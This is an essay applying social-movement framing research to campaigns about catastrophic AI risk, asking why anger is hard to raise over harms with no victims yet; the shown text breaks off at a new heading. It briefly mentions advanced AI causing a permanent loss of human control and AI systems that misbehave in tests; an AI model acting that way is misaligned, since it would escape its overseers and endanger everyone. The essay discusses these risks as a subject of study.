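# Injustice Framing for Risks Without Present Victims: AI Catastrophe and Its Precedents

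## What does a movement need a frame to do?

Injustice framing means presenting a harm as a wrong someone has done, so that people become angry and act. Sociologists find it in most movements for political or economic change. It is easiest when campaigners can point to an injured person and name an offender. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk (the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) cannot straightforwardly do either, because the harm they warn of has not happened.

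A stranger hears two messages about AI. In one, a family sues the maker of a chatbot over the death of a child who had used it heavily. In the other, a campaigner outside an AI company's office warns that everyone may die if the company builds what it is trying to build. The campaigner's warning concerns far more lives, but the stranger would probably be angrier about the child.

The family can say who died and when, name a company, and point to decisions its staff made. They want something a court can grant, and other parents can picture themselves in the same position. The campaigner can cite only a probability of catastrophe. The victims would be everybody, so the campaigner can't yet name a particular person who has been harmed. The culprits might be several companies, their investors, the governments that let them carry on, or people who have not yet done anything. It also isn't obvious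 what a passer-by should do.

### Frames, and why sociologists took them up

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the word "frame" its modern use in 1974. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) explains that he meant the patterns of interpretation people use to locate, perceive, identify and label what goes on around them. A passer-by who sees a man shouting in the street may take him for a drunk, a preacher or someone in need of help, and will behave accordingly. In *Is Framing Enough*, Ryan and Gamson compare a frame to a picture frame, which marks off part of the world, and to the frame of a building, which holds things together.

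A collective action frame is a narrower kind of frame. It is a shared account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what to do, which activists make to move people to act. For Benford and Snow, people create such a frame by negotiating a common meaning with one another, so a pollster could not find it by adding up private opinions.

Until the mid-1980s, according to Benford and Snow, scholars of protest largely ignored the work activists do to create meaning. Older writers described movements' beliefs as if they were fixed. The early "resource mobilization" school, which explained movements by the money, members and organization they could gather, treated beliefs as more or less irrelevant.

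Accounts of movements that leave out beliefs struggle to explain why grievances are common but protest is rare. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992), writing as an activist as well as a sociologist, described his dismay at watching movements fail to rouse people who, judged by their objective interests, should have been protesting. Something has to turn hardship into protest, and framing was a good candidate. In *Sociological Abstracts*, an index of the discipline's literature, Benford and Snow counted one reference to the link between frames and movements for 1986 and 43 for 1998. Polletta and Chen (2011) wrote that framing had held "pride of place" among the concepts scholars had used for the role of culture in movements.

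Gamson thought framing could explain, at best, part of why people keep quiet. Some may lack a political consciousness, but people also stay at home because they know nobody who is going, action is risky, they have a sick child to look after, or the political moment is wrong. Others join first and acquire their convictions afterwards. The same limit applies to AI, where even a perfect message would leave most of the people who heard it at home.

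### Injustice, agency and identity

Gamson looked for three components in a collective action frame.

William Gamson uses "injustice" to mean the moral indignation in a collective action frame. He calls it a "hot cognition", a term from cognitive psychology for a judgment laden with emotion. Someone who agrees that a tax rule is unfair but feels nothing has not made this kind of judgment. People feel this indignation only if they believe that human beings with motives are partly responsible for the harm.

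Gamson (1995) developed this more fully in *Constructing Social Protest*, arguing that the abstractness of the target matters most. Rain on a parade is unfair, but anger at the weather is foolish, and people learn to put up with what nobody caused. When they trace undeserved suffering to the malicious or selfish acts of particular people, they will almost certainly be angry. Greed or indifference is often enough, even without malice. The target can be a corporation or government agency as well as an individual. It can still be blamed if other people's past actions limited its choices, as long as it helped cause the injury or let it continue. An AI developer may plead that its competitors leave it no choice, but on Gamson's account an injustice frame could still apply to it.

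Abstraction is useful to anyone who wants to avoid blame. If "the system" or "human nature" is at fault, there is nobody to be angry with. Critics of the system can make the mistake of blaming an abstraction as easily as its defenders can, and campaigners make it when they attribute the danger of AI to "the race" or "technological progress".

A concrete target may be the wrong one. Fisher (1997), in *Locating Frames in the Discursive Universe*, concludes from the work of Gamson and of Snow and his colleagues that people can build an injustice frame around a target that did not cause their problem. Gamson saw no easy way to avoid both a structural analysis that moves no one and anger at whoever is easiest to blame. He advised picking human targets who have a real connection to the larger forces and some power over those forces.

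Agency, the next component, is people's belief that they themselves can change the situation by acting together, not just that something can be done.

Identity is the sense of a "we" that acts, usually against a "they" with different interests or values. Without a "they", the target tends to stay an abstraction such as hunger, disease or war. Some movements try to speak for a "we" that includes everyone, such as humankind or all good citizens. Gamson called these aggregate frames and doubted that they could produce collective action. If pollution is the enemy and everyone pollutes, then "we" are also the people who have to be stopped, and the call to action becomes a request that individuals behave better. The bare warning that everyone may die from AI is an aggregate frame, so a campaigner who wants to add a "they" has to identify one.

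An experiment that Gamson retells gives some reason to take the "we" seriously. In the 1980s the political scientists Iyengar and Kinder showed people television news edited to include no coverage, some coverage or a great deal of coverage of civil rights, unemployment and Social Security, then asked them to name the country's most important problems. Black viewers responded especially strongly to the civil rights coverage, and elderly viewers to the Social Security coverage, but unemployed viewers responded to the unemployment stories no differently from people with jobs. Iyengar and Kinder suspected that black and elderly viewers saw these issues as their group's problem as well as their own, while the unemployed had no such group to belong to. This explanation is a guess based on only three issues. If it is right, being affected by a problem is not enough to make people respond more strongly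 to it, and an extinction risk affects everyone on Earth roughly as unemployment affects the unemployed, without giving them a group to belong to.

Gamson claimed that every collective action frame contains an injustice component. Benford and Snow find little support for this, since many religious, self-help and identity movements seem to lack one. But they grant that nearly all movements for political or economic change use injustice frames. A campaign to restrain AI companies is a movement of this kind.

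### Four issues in Boston

To see whether these components existed outside pamphlets and speeches, Gamson gathered about forty groups of people in the Boston area who had not been to college and had them discuss four issues: affirmative action, nuclear power, the Arab-Israeli conflict and "troubled industry", mainly the decline of American steel. He compared their conversations with mass media coverage of the same issues.

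The people in Gamson's groups drew on films, advertising slogans and their own lives as well as media commentary, and they valued their own experience above what they had heard second-hand. But every group showed some awareness of the public debate on every issue, and on some issues people built their understanding mainly or even entirely from the media. Gamson reports that frames used by movements but left out of mass media commentary rarely came up in the conversations. This suggests that an account of who is being wronged will rarely reach other people if it circulates only among activists.

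Injustice was central and highly visible in media coverage of affirmative action. It also appeared in coverage of the steel industry. Commentators blamed the Japanese for taking American jobs, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and his allies for burdening industry with safety rules, but they did not blame the steel companies for deciding to stop investing. Injustice frames had very low visibility in coverage of the Arab-Israeli conflict and nuclear power.

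The nuclear result is especially relevant because it concerns a technology whose worst harms were, for most Americans, only a possibility. Gamson had chosen the issue partly for features that AI now seems to share. It did not seem to set any major social group in America against another, and experts claimed privileged knowledge of it more than they did on the other three issues. He later conceded that such features are not inherent in an issue. Whether people regard a question as technical, or as close to their own lives, depends on how someone has framed it.

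Media coverage of nuclear power, by contrast, conveyed agency. Citizen action became visible and stayed visible, even though officials belittled it, and Gamson's 1995 chapter concludes that the coverage probably helped the movement more than it hurt. Anyone thinking of ordering a reactor could see that years of well-publicized local protest might follow.

A movement can be prominent on television while its complaint is nearly absent, as happened in 1977 when the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The networks told the story as a contest between the Alliance and the state's governor, and very little of the commentary concerned nuclear power itself. Viewers saw backpacks, guitars and Frisbees. ABC let two members speak about their determination to stop the plant but left out everything they said about their reasons. The movement wanted to appear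 as the people, across lines of race and class, against the nuclear industry and its friends in government. Some commentators instead cast its members as comfortable young people who could afford to do without economic growth.

So a movement against a technological risk can become powerful even when the general public hears hardly anything about who has been wronged. This is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, and it counts slightly against Gamson's own emphasis on injustice. But it doesn't show that the activists themselves managed without a sense of injustice. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) traces the American movement to the early 1970s, when changes in financial and energy markets threatened the nuclear industry and political elites came to its defence. Their defence exposed how power was distributed, gave opponents a visible target and created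 a shared sense of injustice, and protest followed. On this account, people were stirred by what officials and companies were doing at the time, which gave them someone to blame in a way that a possible future reactor accident did not.

### Diagnosis, prognosis and a reason to move

In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford approached the subject from the activist's side and divided framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies what is wrong and who is to blame, prognostic framing proposes what should be done, and motivational framing gives reasons to act now. They were adapting an older scheme. In *Symbolic Content*, an annotated reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the sociologist Pamela Oliver complains that later scholars credit them with a division that John Wilson had made in a 1973 textbook.

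A case from Gamson's material on the steel industry shows how the tasks fit his components. In 1969 the conglomerate Lykes bought Youngstown Sheet and Tube, a steel company in Ohio's Mahoning Valley. Lykes used the company's cash to service the debt from the purchase and to buy other firms, and did not modernize the plant. In September 1977 it announced that it would close its largest mill in the area and lay off 4,100 people. Local religious leaders formed a coalition and, at the suggestion of steelworkers, proposed that the workers and the community buy and run the mill.

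The diagnosis was that absentee owners had drained a working plant. This is also Gamson's injustice component, since the loss was undeserved and resulted from a company's choices. The prognosis was a detailed plan for "Community Steel", with a board of fifteen, six of them elected by the workers, six by stockholders and three by a community corporation. Gamson's scheme has no separate component for such a plan, which is a real difference from Benford and Snow's. The motivational part was the appeal to residents to pledge their savings, and thousands did. Benford and Snow equate this task with Gamson's agency. Identity has no task of its own but is part of all three, because the valley is the "we" who lost the mill and could buy it, and Lykes is the "they".

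The frame was well made, but the plan to save the mill failed when the Carter administration would not support the loan guarantees. National commentators had given the effort little help. Gamson examined two weeks of commentary in fifty daily newspapers, three television networks and three newsmagazines, published while the steel crisis was in the news, and found no mention of the citizens' effort.

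Each task can fail on its own. People may blame one party and be angry at another. Bert Klandermans and his colleagues found that Dutch farmers held the European Union responsible for their situation but directed their anger at the Dutch government. A prognosis can also leave the audience with nothing to do. Fisher reports Snow and Benford's warning that movements should not present a problem as hopeless, suggest that advanced technology or some other force outside most people's control will solve it, or leave unclear what action people might take. Warnings about AI are prone to all of these mistakes. A campaigner who thinks that catastrophe is nearly certain, or that only a few specialists can prevent it, may be sincere and still give listeners nothing to do.

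Motivational framing can also undermine itself. Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement and found that activists gave four kinds of reasons for acting: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action would work, and action was a duty. The more they emphasized severity and urgency, the less they believed they could succeed. They compensated by emphasizing duty.

### Joining one grievance to another

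A frame that satisfies the activists who made it may mean nothing to the people they hope to recruit. Sociologists call a frame's ability to convince and move those people its resonance. In 1986 Snow and three colleagues named four ways activists try to align their account with what potential supporters already believe.

- **Frame bridging** links two separate grievances, whose supporters might agree with each other but have had no connection, into one campaign or argument.
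- **Frame amplification** takes a value or belief that people already hold and makes it more vivid, so that it bears on the issue at hand.
- **Frame extension** widens a movement's programme to take in concerns that matter to possible recruits but were marginal to its original aims.
- **Frame transformation** replaces an old understanding with a new one, so that people come to see as a wrong what they had taken for bad luck or the normal order of things.

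Bridging is an obvious temptation for the campaigner outside the AI company's office. The bereaved family's case has a victim, a defendant and a demand. If the campaigner can persuade people that the carelessness behind the child's death also endangers everyone, the warning gains a culprit and some of the anger it lacked. The argument then depends on whether the death and the wider danger really have the same cause.

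## What makes a frame resonate, and how well has the theory been tested?

Benford and Snow say that a frame resonates when people find it credible and salient, meaning that it matters to them. A frame is credible if campaigners' claims and conduct are consistent, if people can see evidence for it, and if the speaker has some standing. It is salient if it touches values central to people's lives, fits their own experience, and fits the stories their culture already tells. The claim that AI could end humanity easily meets some of these conditions but falls far short of one.

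### One sentence, six conditions

A frame's consistency depends on what campaigners do as well as what they say. In 1989 ordinary Chinese citizens rallied quickly to the student democracy movement, partly because the students at Tiananmen Square seemed to act on their words and the government did not. The American anti-abortion group Operation Rescue preached nonviolence but used tactics that broke with it, which hurt its chances of wider support. The claim "AI could end humanity" does not contradict itself, so its consistency depends on who makes it. Someone who has left a well-paid AI job over the danger has acted consistently with the claim. The head of an AI company who makes it and then goes back to building AI needs to explain the apparent contradiction, and some listeners will decide that the warning is insincere.

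A frame has "empirical credibility", or fit with evidence, if at least some potential supporters can point to something they read as a sign that its claim is right. The claim need not be true. The Chinese students could point to Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union as evidence that a communist state could change. Benford and Snow even count Heaven's Gate as meeting this standard, though its members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft behind a comet would take them to heaven. An AI campaigner can point to systems that grow more capable or misbehave in tests, but these are signs of the danger, not instances of it. A worried listener will take a misbehaving system as a warning, while an unworried one will see a fault that engineers will fix. The claim is therefore credible to only part of the audience. That is enough to start a movement, but Benford and Snow suspect that movements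 struggle to grow when only a small core finds their evidence believable.

The speaker's standing can make the frame more credible. Groups in the nuclear disarmament movement invited former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to speak at rallies and press conferences. AI researchers who warn about their own field have the same kind of authority. But the people who know most about advanced AI are often the people building it, so their work can seem inconsistent with their warnings. Former insiders avoid this problem because they no longer do that work.

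The sentence gains considerable salience from the value at stake, which is central because nearly everyone wants to stay alive and wants their children to. But that value is so widely shared that an AI company can appeal to it too, by promising cures for disease.

The sentence fails on fit with experience. Nobody has lived through anything like the end of humanity, and most people know AI as a program that helps with an email or gets a fact wrong. Experience can also count against a message. Benford and Snow cite Alena Heitlinger's work on Czech women, many of whom rejected the goal of women's equality in the 1990s. Under communism the state had imposed paid employment on them, which left them exhausted by two jobs, one of them at home. Someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may resist the warning for a similar reason.

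Warnings of AI catastrophe seem to meet the last condition, fit with familiar stories, easily, because for generations films and novels have told of machines turning on their makers. Sounding like fiction may also make the warnings harder to take seriously. Benford and Snow describe the conditions as interacting, but they don't say what happens when meeting one makes another harder to meet.

They also don't say how much each condition matters. They introduce all six of their predictions with the word "hypothetically", and they admit that researchers had barely studied consistency and had never directly tested the relative importance of central values. This leaves a lot of room to explain outcomes after the fact. For example, a sociologist could credit the expert speakers and the familiar story if "AI could end humanity" brought a million people onto the streets, or blame the claim's distance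 from daily life if nobody came.

### Working backwards from success

Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, made the same complaint in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*. He wrote that he and his colleagues tended to start from a movement that had succeeded, look up what its activists had said, and assume that the words had caused the success. This reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that the frame resonated is that people came, which is what the resonance is supposed to explain. Researchers could avoid this by studying campaigns whose frames failed, but they had hardly studied any. Benford concluded that his field had not shown that collective action frames affect mobilization at all.

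Several of Benford's other complaints help to explain why. Researchers had spent much of their effort naming frames. Benford listed dozens, including "killer drunk" and "wild boys", and said that the word had become a cliché. Researchers had produced almost no definitions precise enough to test a prediction. They relied on interviews with leading activists, newspaper stories and movement documents, so they knew far more about what leaders said than about what recruits heard. They also wrote about activists as if they had no feelings, although the theory needs to explain how people become angry enough to act. Benford admitted that the 1986 article on frame alignment, which he co-wrote, had this fault.

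One reply is to compare places where a movement took hold with places where it did not. As Ketelaars (2016) recounts in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, Holly McCammon did this for the American women's suffrage campaign between 1866 and 1914. Some campaigners used a justice frame, arguing that women were citizens just like men. Others used what McCammon calls an expediency frame, arguing that women should vote because they had special womanly skills. The expediency frame made a state more likely to have a suffrage association, but the justice frame did not.

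This is a real test because the justice frame could have failed, and it did. The result also shows that naming a wrong does not always help. But McCammon's explanation, that the justice frame did not resonate because it challenged traditional beliefs, is still partly circular. To avoid the circularity completely, researchers would have to measure how traditional each audience was and predict the result before looking at it.

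### What protesters repeat

Ketelaars tested two predictions with a method that separates a frame's qualities from its success. Benford and Snow predicted that frames close to everyday experience do better, and Gamson predicted that people respond more to a specific target than to an abstract one. Gamson's prediction isn't among the six conditions, but it matters a good deal for a sentence in which the only culprit is "AI".

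Her data came from 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. More than half were against budget cuts, and the rest concerned the environment, discrimination or the political system. Researchers gave out more than 20,000 questionnaires and got about 30 per cent back. The opening questions asked protesters in their own words why they had come, who or what was to blame, and what should be done. Ketelaars and two colleagues broke the organizers' published platforms into 583 separate claims. For each claim, coders then counted how many of the 5,495 protesters who had answered all three questions made the same point, in whatever words. That count was the measure of how much the claim resonated.

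Coders also used each claim's content to judge whether it concerned people's daily lives and how specific its blame was. "Students shouldn't have to pay more to study" counted as daily life, while "Fiscal transparency is too low" did not.

On average, 13 per cent of protesters repeated a daily-life claim and 7 per cent repeated one of the others. Her statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, puts the ratio at about 1.4, lower than those percentages suggest. How specifically organizers assigned blame made a larger difference. When they blamed an abstract cause such as "the economic system", 13 per cent of protesters blamed it too. The figure was 22 per cent for a general actor such as "banks" and 35 per cent for a specific person, party or organization. "The current government" counted as specific, so organizers don't need to blame an individual. Part of the gap between these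 figures may come from the question, since it is easier to answer "who or what is to blame" with a name than with a process.

Whether a claim was the demonstration's main message mattered more than either quality. Almost half of protesters repeated a main claim, but only 13 per cent repeated a secondary one. About half of what protesters wrote had no counterpart in the organizers' platform.

The environmental demonstrations are the closest in the sample to a campaign about catastrophic AI risk. Only 18 per cent of their claims about problems and solutions touched daily life, compared with 61 per cent at the protests against cuts. Environmental protesters also repeated fewer of their organizers' claims, but the difference disappeared once Ketelaars controlled for the qualities of the frames. This suggests that they repeated fewer claims because the message was remote from daily life rather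 than because of the subject itself. They remained less likely to agree with their organizers about who was to blame, which Ketelaars attributes to the number of possible culprits, a problem AI campaigners also face.

Ketelaars also compared two Dutch student protests against the same planned cuts, organized largely by the same people. In Amsterdam in May 2010, the organizers talked mainly about education as the motor of the economy and blamed politics in general. In The Hague eight months later, they said more about students' chances of personal development and blamed a minister, Halbe Zijlstra, and a party. The average claim resonated with 12.5 per cent of protesters in The Hague and 8.7 per cent in Amsterdam. Platform length may explain part of this gap, because The Hague's platform had 18 claims against Amsterdam's 30, and Ketelaars's model shows that protesters repeat each claim less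 often when there are more of them. On blame, where the change of target should have shown up most clearly, the difference was only 24 per cent against 22.

The largest limitation of these findings is the sample. Everyone in it had already decided to protest, and the project covered only events where researchers expected at least 2,000 people, so the data exclude frames that brought nobody out. Ketelaars also surveyed people just once, so she can't tell whether the organizers persuaded them or they already agreed. She guesses that a frame that fails with protesters will probably fail with everyone else. She may be right, but a frame that works with protesters won't necessarily work with other people. Even if a survey of protesters outside an AI company's office found that they all repeated "AI could end humanity", it wouldn't explain why passersby didn't join them.

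Francesca Polletta's work gives a reason to doubt that being specific always helps a frame resonate. She studied the stories that black students told about the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960, which they described as spontaneous and spreading like a fever. The stories left out much of how the protests had come about, and she argued that this ambiguity helped draw people in. A detailed account of how AI might kill everyone gives listeners many steps to reject. The bare claim that it might do so leaves them to imagine how, which might make it more persuasive, though it still gives them nobody to be angry with.

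### Do angry people protest?

Psychologists ask whether people feel wronged, think their group can win and identify with that group, and then see whether the people who do are also the ones who protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled 182 samples from such studies. *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) pooled 403 samples, with more than 120,000 people, and added moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong. The 2021 figures below come from the paper's online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. By the usual convention in psychology, .30 is medium-sized.

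| Correlation with collective action | 2008, all samples | 2021, samples that can't show cause | 2021, samples that might (number) | 2021, attitudes and intentions | 2021, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .37 | .29 (9) | .39 | .25 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .37 | .40 (7) | .40 | .24 |
| Identity | .38 | .40 | .39 (6) | .43 | .30 |
| Moral conviction | not included | .35 | .44 (8) | .36 | .35 |

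Gamson's three components predict collective action about equally well, but none predicts it very well alone, since a correlation of .35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences between people. In the 2021 data, injustice, efficacy and identity together accounted for about 27 per cent. Selective publication doesn't seem to have inflated the figures, because the unpublished studies found stronger correlations than the published ones.

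The 2008 analysis also supports Gamson's view that injustice has to be felt. Measures of anger or resentment correlated with collective action at .49, compared with .31 for a group of measures that covered either less emotional judgments of unfairness or a mix of judgment and emotion. A sense of injustice predicted action better when the group's disadvantage came from a particular event or decision than when it was built into the social structure. Identity predicted action equally well in both cases.

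It isn't clear how far this applies to catastrophic AI risk. Van Zomeren and colleagues included only protest against a group's shared disadvantage. One of their examples does involve a future harm, to residents who learn that someone plans to build a wind farm near their homes. But those residents are a specific group who know they would be affected, not humanity as a whole.

These correlations don't show what causes what. Anger may lead people to protest, but protesting may also make people angrier and more attached to the group. A third factor, such as having politically active friends, could cause both. The measures also overlap, because many of these studies counted approval of protest as collective action, and calling a policy unfair is already close to approving of a protest against it.

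Van Zomeren and colleagues replied that reverse influence could not be strong enough to overturn the causal reading. They found that correlations were about as large in samples where researchers had manipulated the belief or used it to predict later action as in the rest (.37 against .36 for injustice). This is only a partial answer, because measuring anger before a protest rules out the protest as its cause but not the politically active friends. The 2021 supplement also classes very few samples as allowing a causal reading, only nine for injustice, with a margin of error from .15 to .41.

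These studies measure what people feel and mostly leave out what campaigners said to them. Even a firm finding that anger causes protest would therefore not show that an injustice frame made anyone angry.

An experiment can close that gap because researchers write the messages and randomly assign people to read them before measuring the response. They therefore choose the frame before they know whether it will succeed. Researchers have begun to do this with messages about AI, but such experiments usually measure what people say they would do. In the 2021 data, the correlation between injustice and collective action was .39 for attitudes and intentions but only .25 for behaviour, which included people's own reports of past actions.

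## Why is anger hard to raise over a risk that has no victims yet?

People usually get angry on behalf of someone, even if only themselves, and a warning about AI catastrophe can't easily point to that person. But "no victims yet" covers several situations, and it is harder for campaigners to raise anger in some than in others.

### Three ways a victim can be missing

People can feel strongly about a harm that hasn't happened yet when they know who is in danger and that person can still be saved. In 1987 a child the press called "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent over $700,000. People feared she would die, but she survived.

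A risk may be certain to have victims even though nobody can say who they will be. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) contrasts Baby Jessica with the thousands of children who will almost surely die in car accidents in the coming year. Those children are alive now, but nobody knows which children they are, and hardly anyone sends money to help them.

There may never be a victim, because the danger may pass. The possible victims of human extinction also include people who would be born only if humanity survived, and who would then have nothing to complain about.

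Catastrophic AI risk is an odd mixture of these. Identifying the victims is hardly a problem, since extinction would kill everyone alive, including people any listener could name. The harm lies in the future, but so did the death that Baby Jessica's rescuers were trying to prevent. The greater difficulty is that there may never be any victims.

### Eighty deaths or none

Suppose a company exposes each of a town's 8,000 residents to a 1 per cent chance of death. It could do this by leaking a poison, with each person's survival independent of everyone else's. The average toll would be 8,000 × 0.01 = 80 deaths. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(8,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9, so the toll would nearly always fall between 60 and 100. The chance that nobody dies is 0.99⁸⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁴.

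The company could instead build a dam above the town with a 1 per cent chance of bursting and drowning everyone.

| | Poison (independent risk) | Dam (shared risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deaths | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |

If a company's poison were certain to kill one in 100 residents of a town, and a dam had a one in 100 chance of bursting and killing them all, a resident who cared only about her own survival would have no reason to prefer either risk. For a protest movement, the two are very different. The poison would fill hospital beds, bereaved families would find one another, and the company could not claim that nobody had been hurt. In 99 cases out of 100, the dam's owner could claim exactly that, and anyone who had complained would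 look like a crank. If the dam did burst, no residents would survive to complain.

The risk of extinction by AI is like the dam, with eight billion people living in the valley. Anger that began only after the first death would come too late. The absence of deaths so far is weak evidence of safety, because a dam with a 1 per cent chance of bursting would probably still be standing. The comparison is imperfect because a catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors, and smaller accidents might come first and give people victims to point to.

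People may have a rational reason to care less about those who might never be harmed. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that the future is uncertain as well as distant, and suggest that people may favour near-term problems because they prefer surer outcomes. They call this preference a "fundamental and rational" part of decision-making. It is a fair defence of someone who would rather fund a malaria clinic than speculate about the next century, but it is weaker for someone who is outraged by the poison and indifferent to the dam, since the average number of deaths is the same. Moral philosophers can debate whether the dam's owner has already wronged the town by exposing it to the risk, but people may become angry or stay indifferent without settling that question.

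### Looking for someone who suffers

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) proposes that people judge wrongs against a template in which an agent acts intentionally and a vulnerable "patient" suffers as a result. The more closely an act matches this template, the more immoral it seems. A man beating a child matches it almost perfectly. An AI company that trains a larger model more or less fits the role of agent, but there is no patient yet, so the theory would predict that campaigners will have trouble raising anger over it.

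The theory also holds that when an act strikes people as wrong and nobody has visibly suffered, they tend to perceive a victim anyway. In experiments that Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward published in 2014, participants judged disgusting or sacrilegious acts designed to hurt nobody. Participants who had to answer quickly were more likely to report a victim. Gray and his colleagues took this as a sign that the victim came to mind at once, since people in a hurry have less time to invent one as a justification.

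This is more encouraging for AI campaigners, because listeners who already think that a company is gambling with humanity may imagine the victims themselves, probably starting with their own children. But they have to see a wrong before they will look for a victim. Many people already object to private sacrilege, but most know of no rule that training a large model breaks. Someone who regards AI development as ordinary business therefore has no reason to imagine a victim. On this theory, a campaigner might get further by first showing that a company has broken a promise or ignored its own warnings, and then letting the audience work out who could suffer.

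Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists dispute the theory, arguing that people condemn some acts without any thought of harm and look for victims afterwards to defend their judgment. It is also unclear what evidence would refute the theory, since it counts whatever the observer perceives as harm.

People can be much more willing to accept a killing when they don't know who the victim is. *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) describes five experiments in which 2,204 people considered a military pilot who could bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but over twice as many did when they didn't know who the bystander was. Some of them may have guessed that a person near an enemy target was probably an enemy too, which has more to do with guilt than sympathy. Nobody can make that guess about the victims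 of extinction, because they would include every child in the world.

### One child against a number

Most of the research on absent victims is about charity. Its best-known result is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more readily than people known only as a statistic.

At a university in Pennsylvania, Small and her colleagues paid 121 people five dollars each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about hunger in Africa. Others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl. People who read the facts gave $1.17 on average, and people who read about the girl gave $2.83.

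The experiment was designed to test whether people can learn to be consistent. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that specific people move us more than statistics do. After the lesson, donations to the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the facts hardly changed, at $1.26. Campaigners who scold an audience for caring more about one death than about billions might therefore only reduce the sympathy already there.

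Emotion was supposed to be the explanation, but the evidence for it was less clear. Participants who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the facts. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated when people read about the girl without the lesson, which Small and colleagues call suggestive.

A photograph also gives people information, so they might have given more because of what they learned about the girl. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had tried to avoid this problem by giving people no personal details. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could give some of it to participants who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it was about to be drawn. In a second test, people gave more to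 a housing charity when a letter said that the family "has been selected" than when it said the family "will be selected", though neither letter identified the family.

Those results fit the dam well. If the difference between "has been" and "will be" is enough to reduce generosity, a risk that may never harm anyone should reduce it further. But the same literature also finds that people respond more to a large proportion of a group than to a large number of individuals, so ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm them more than ten in a country of millions. A single identified victim is 100 per cent of a group of one, and extinction would kill 100 per cent of humanity. If only proportions mattered, preventing extinction should move people as much as any other cause.

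Campaigners shouldn't rely too heavily on the identifiable victim effect, because the evidence for it has weakened badly. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05, which accounts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the differences between people. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, and when other features were present, such as a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the need. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies to allow for selective publication, the average correlation fell to .002, which is practically zero.

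Maier and colleagues also repeated the charity experiment in a preregistered study, fixing their predictions and analysis before they collected data. Identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication. It doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke, because its participants decided what to do with imaginary money, whereas the people in Pennsylvania had real dollar bills. A separate preregistered study of 1,835 Americans, also using a hypothetical donation, tested a related claim by Kogut and Ritov. It found no effect of identifying a sick child, or of asking for help for one child rather than eight.

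The number of victims may still matter even if their names and faces don't. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, suggests that people help less as the group of victims grows. This conflicts with the result from the 1,835 Americans, and it is uncertain how either finding would extend to eight billion victims.

All of these experiments concern sympathy and money, but an injustice frame needs anger. Small and colleagues report that a 2005 study by Small and Loewenstein found people were angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and that this anger helped explain why they punished the identified one more. A movement that can't identify its victims might therefore recover some of the missing anger by identifying a culprit. Given what has happened to the donation experiments, this study deserves a large replication too.

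### An invented victim of a nerve agent

Tabi Ward led an experiment on the same question, using stories about AI, for her honours thesis. Her co-author Michael Noetel described it in May 2024. The researchers wrote short stories, first drafted by ChatGPT, about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. They gave one story to each of 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

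Every story raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it very slightly more. The coefficient was .06 with a p-value of .016, meaning a difference at least this large would occur less than 2 per cent of the time if the type of victim had no effect. In a sample of this size, that result corresponds to a correlation of roughly .06, almost the same as Lee and Feeley's average before Maier and colleagues corrected it.

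Participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for most of the extra concern. A feeling of control over the risk accounted for none of it. This analysis can't show that vividness caused the concern, because the researchers measured vividness but did not vary it separately. People may call a story vivid because it already worries them.

The most compelling story the researchers tested was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. They had invented this victim, while the other stories came from news reports. An audience doesn't seem to need a real victim in order to worry, which is encouraging for anyone who warns about harms that haven't happened. But the story also differed from the others in its subject, and a nerve agent is frightening whoever designs it. It also describes only one death. A story in which everyone dies might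 not work the same way, since the reader would have to pick out one person or try to imagine all the deaths.

### Concern is not action

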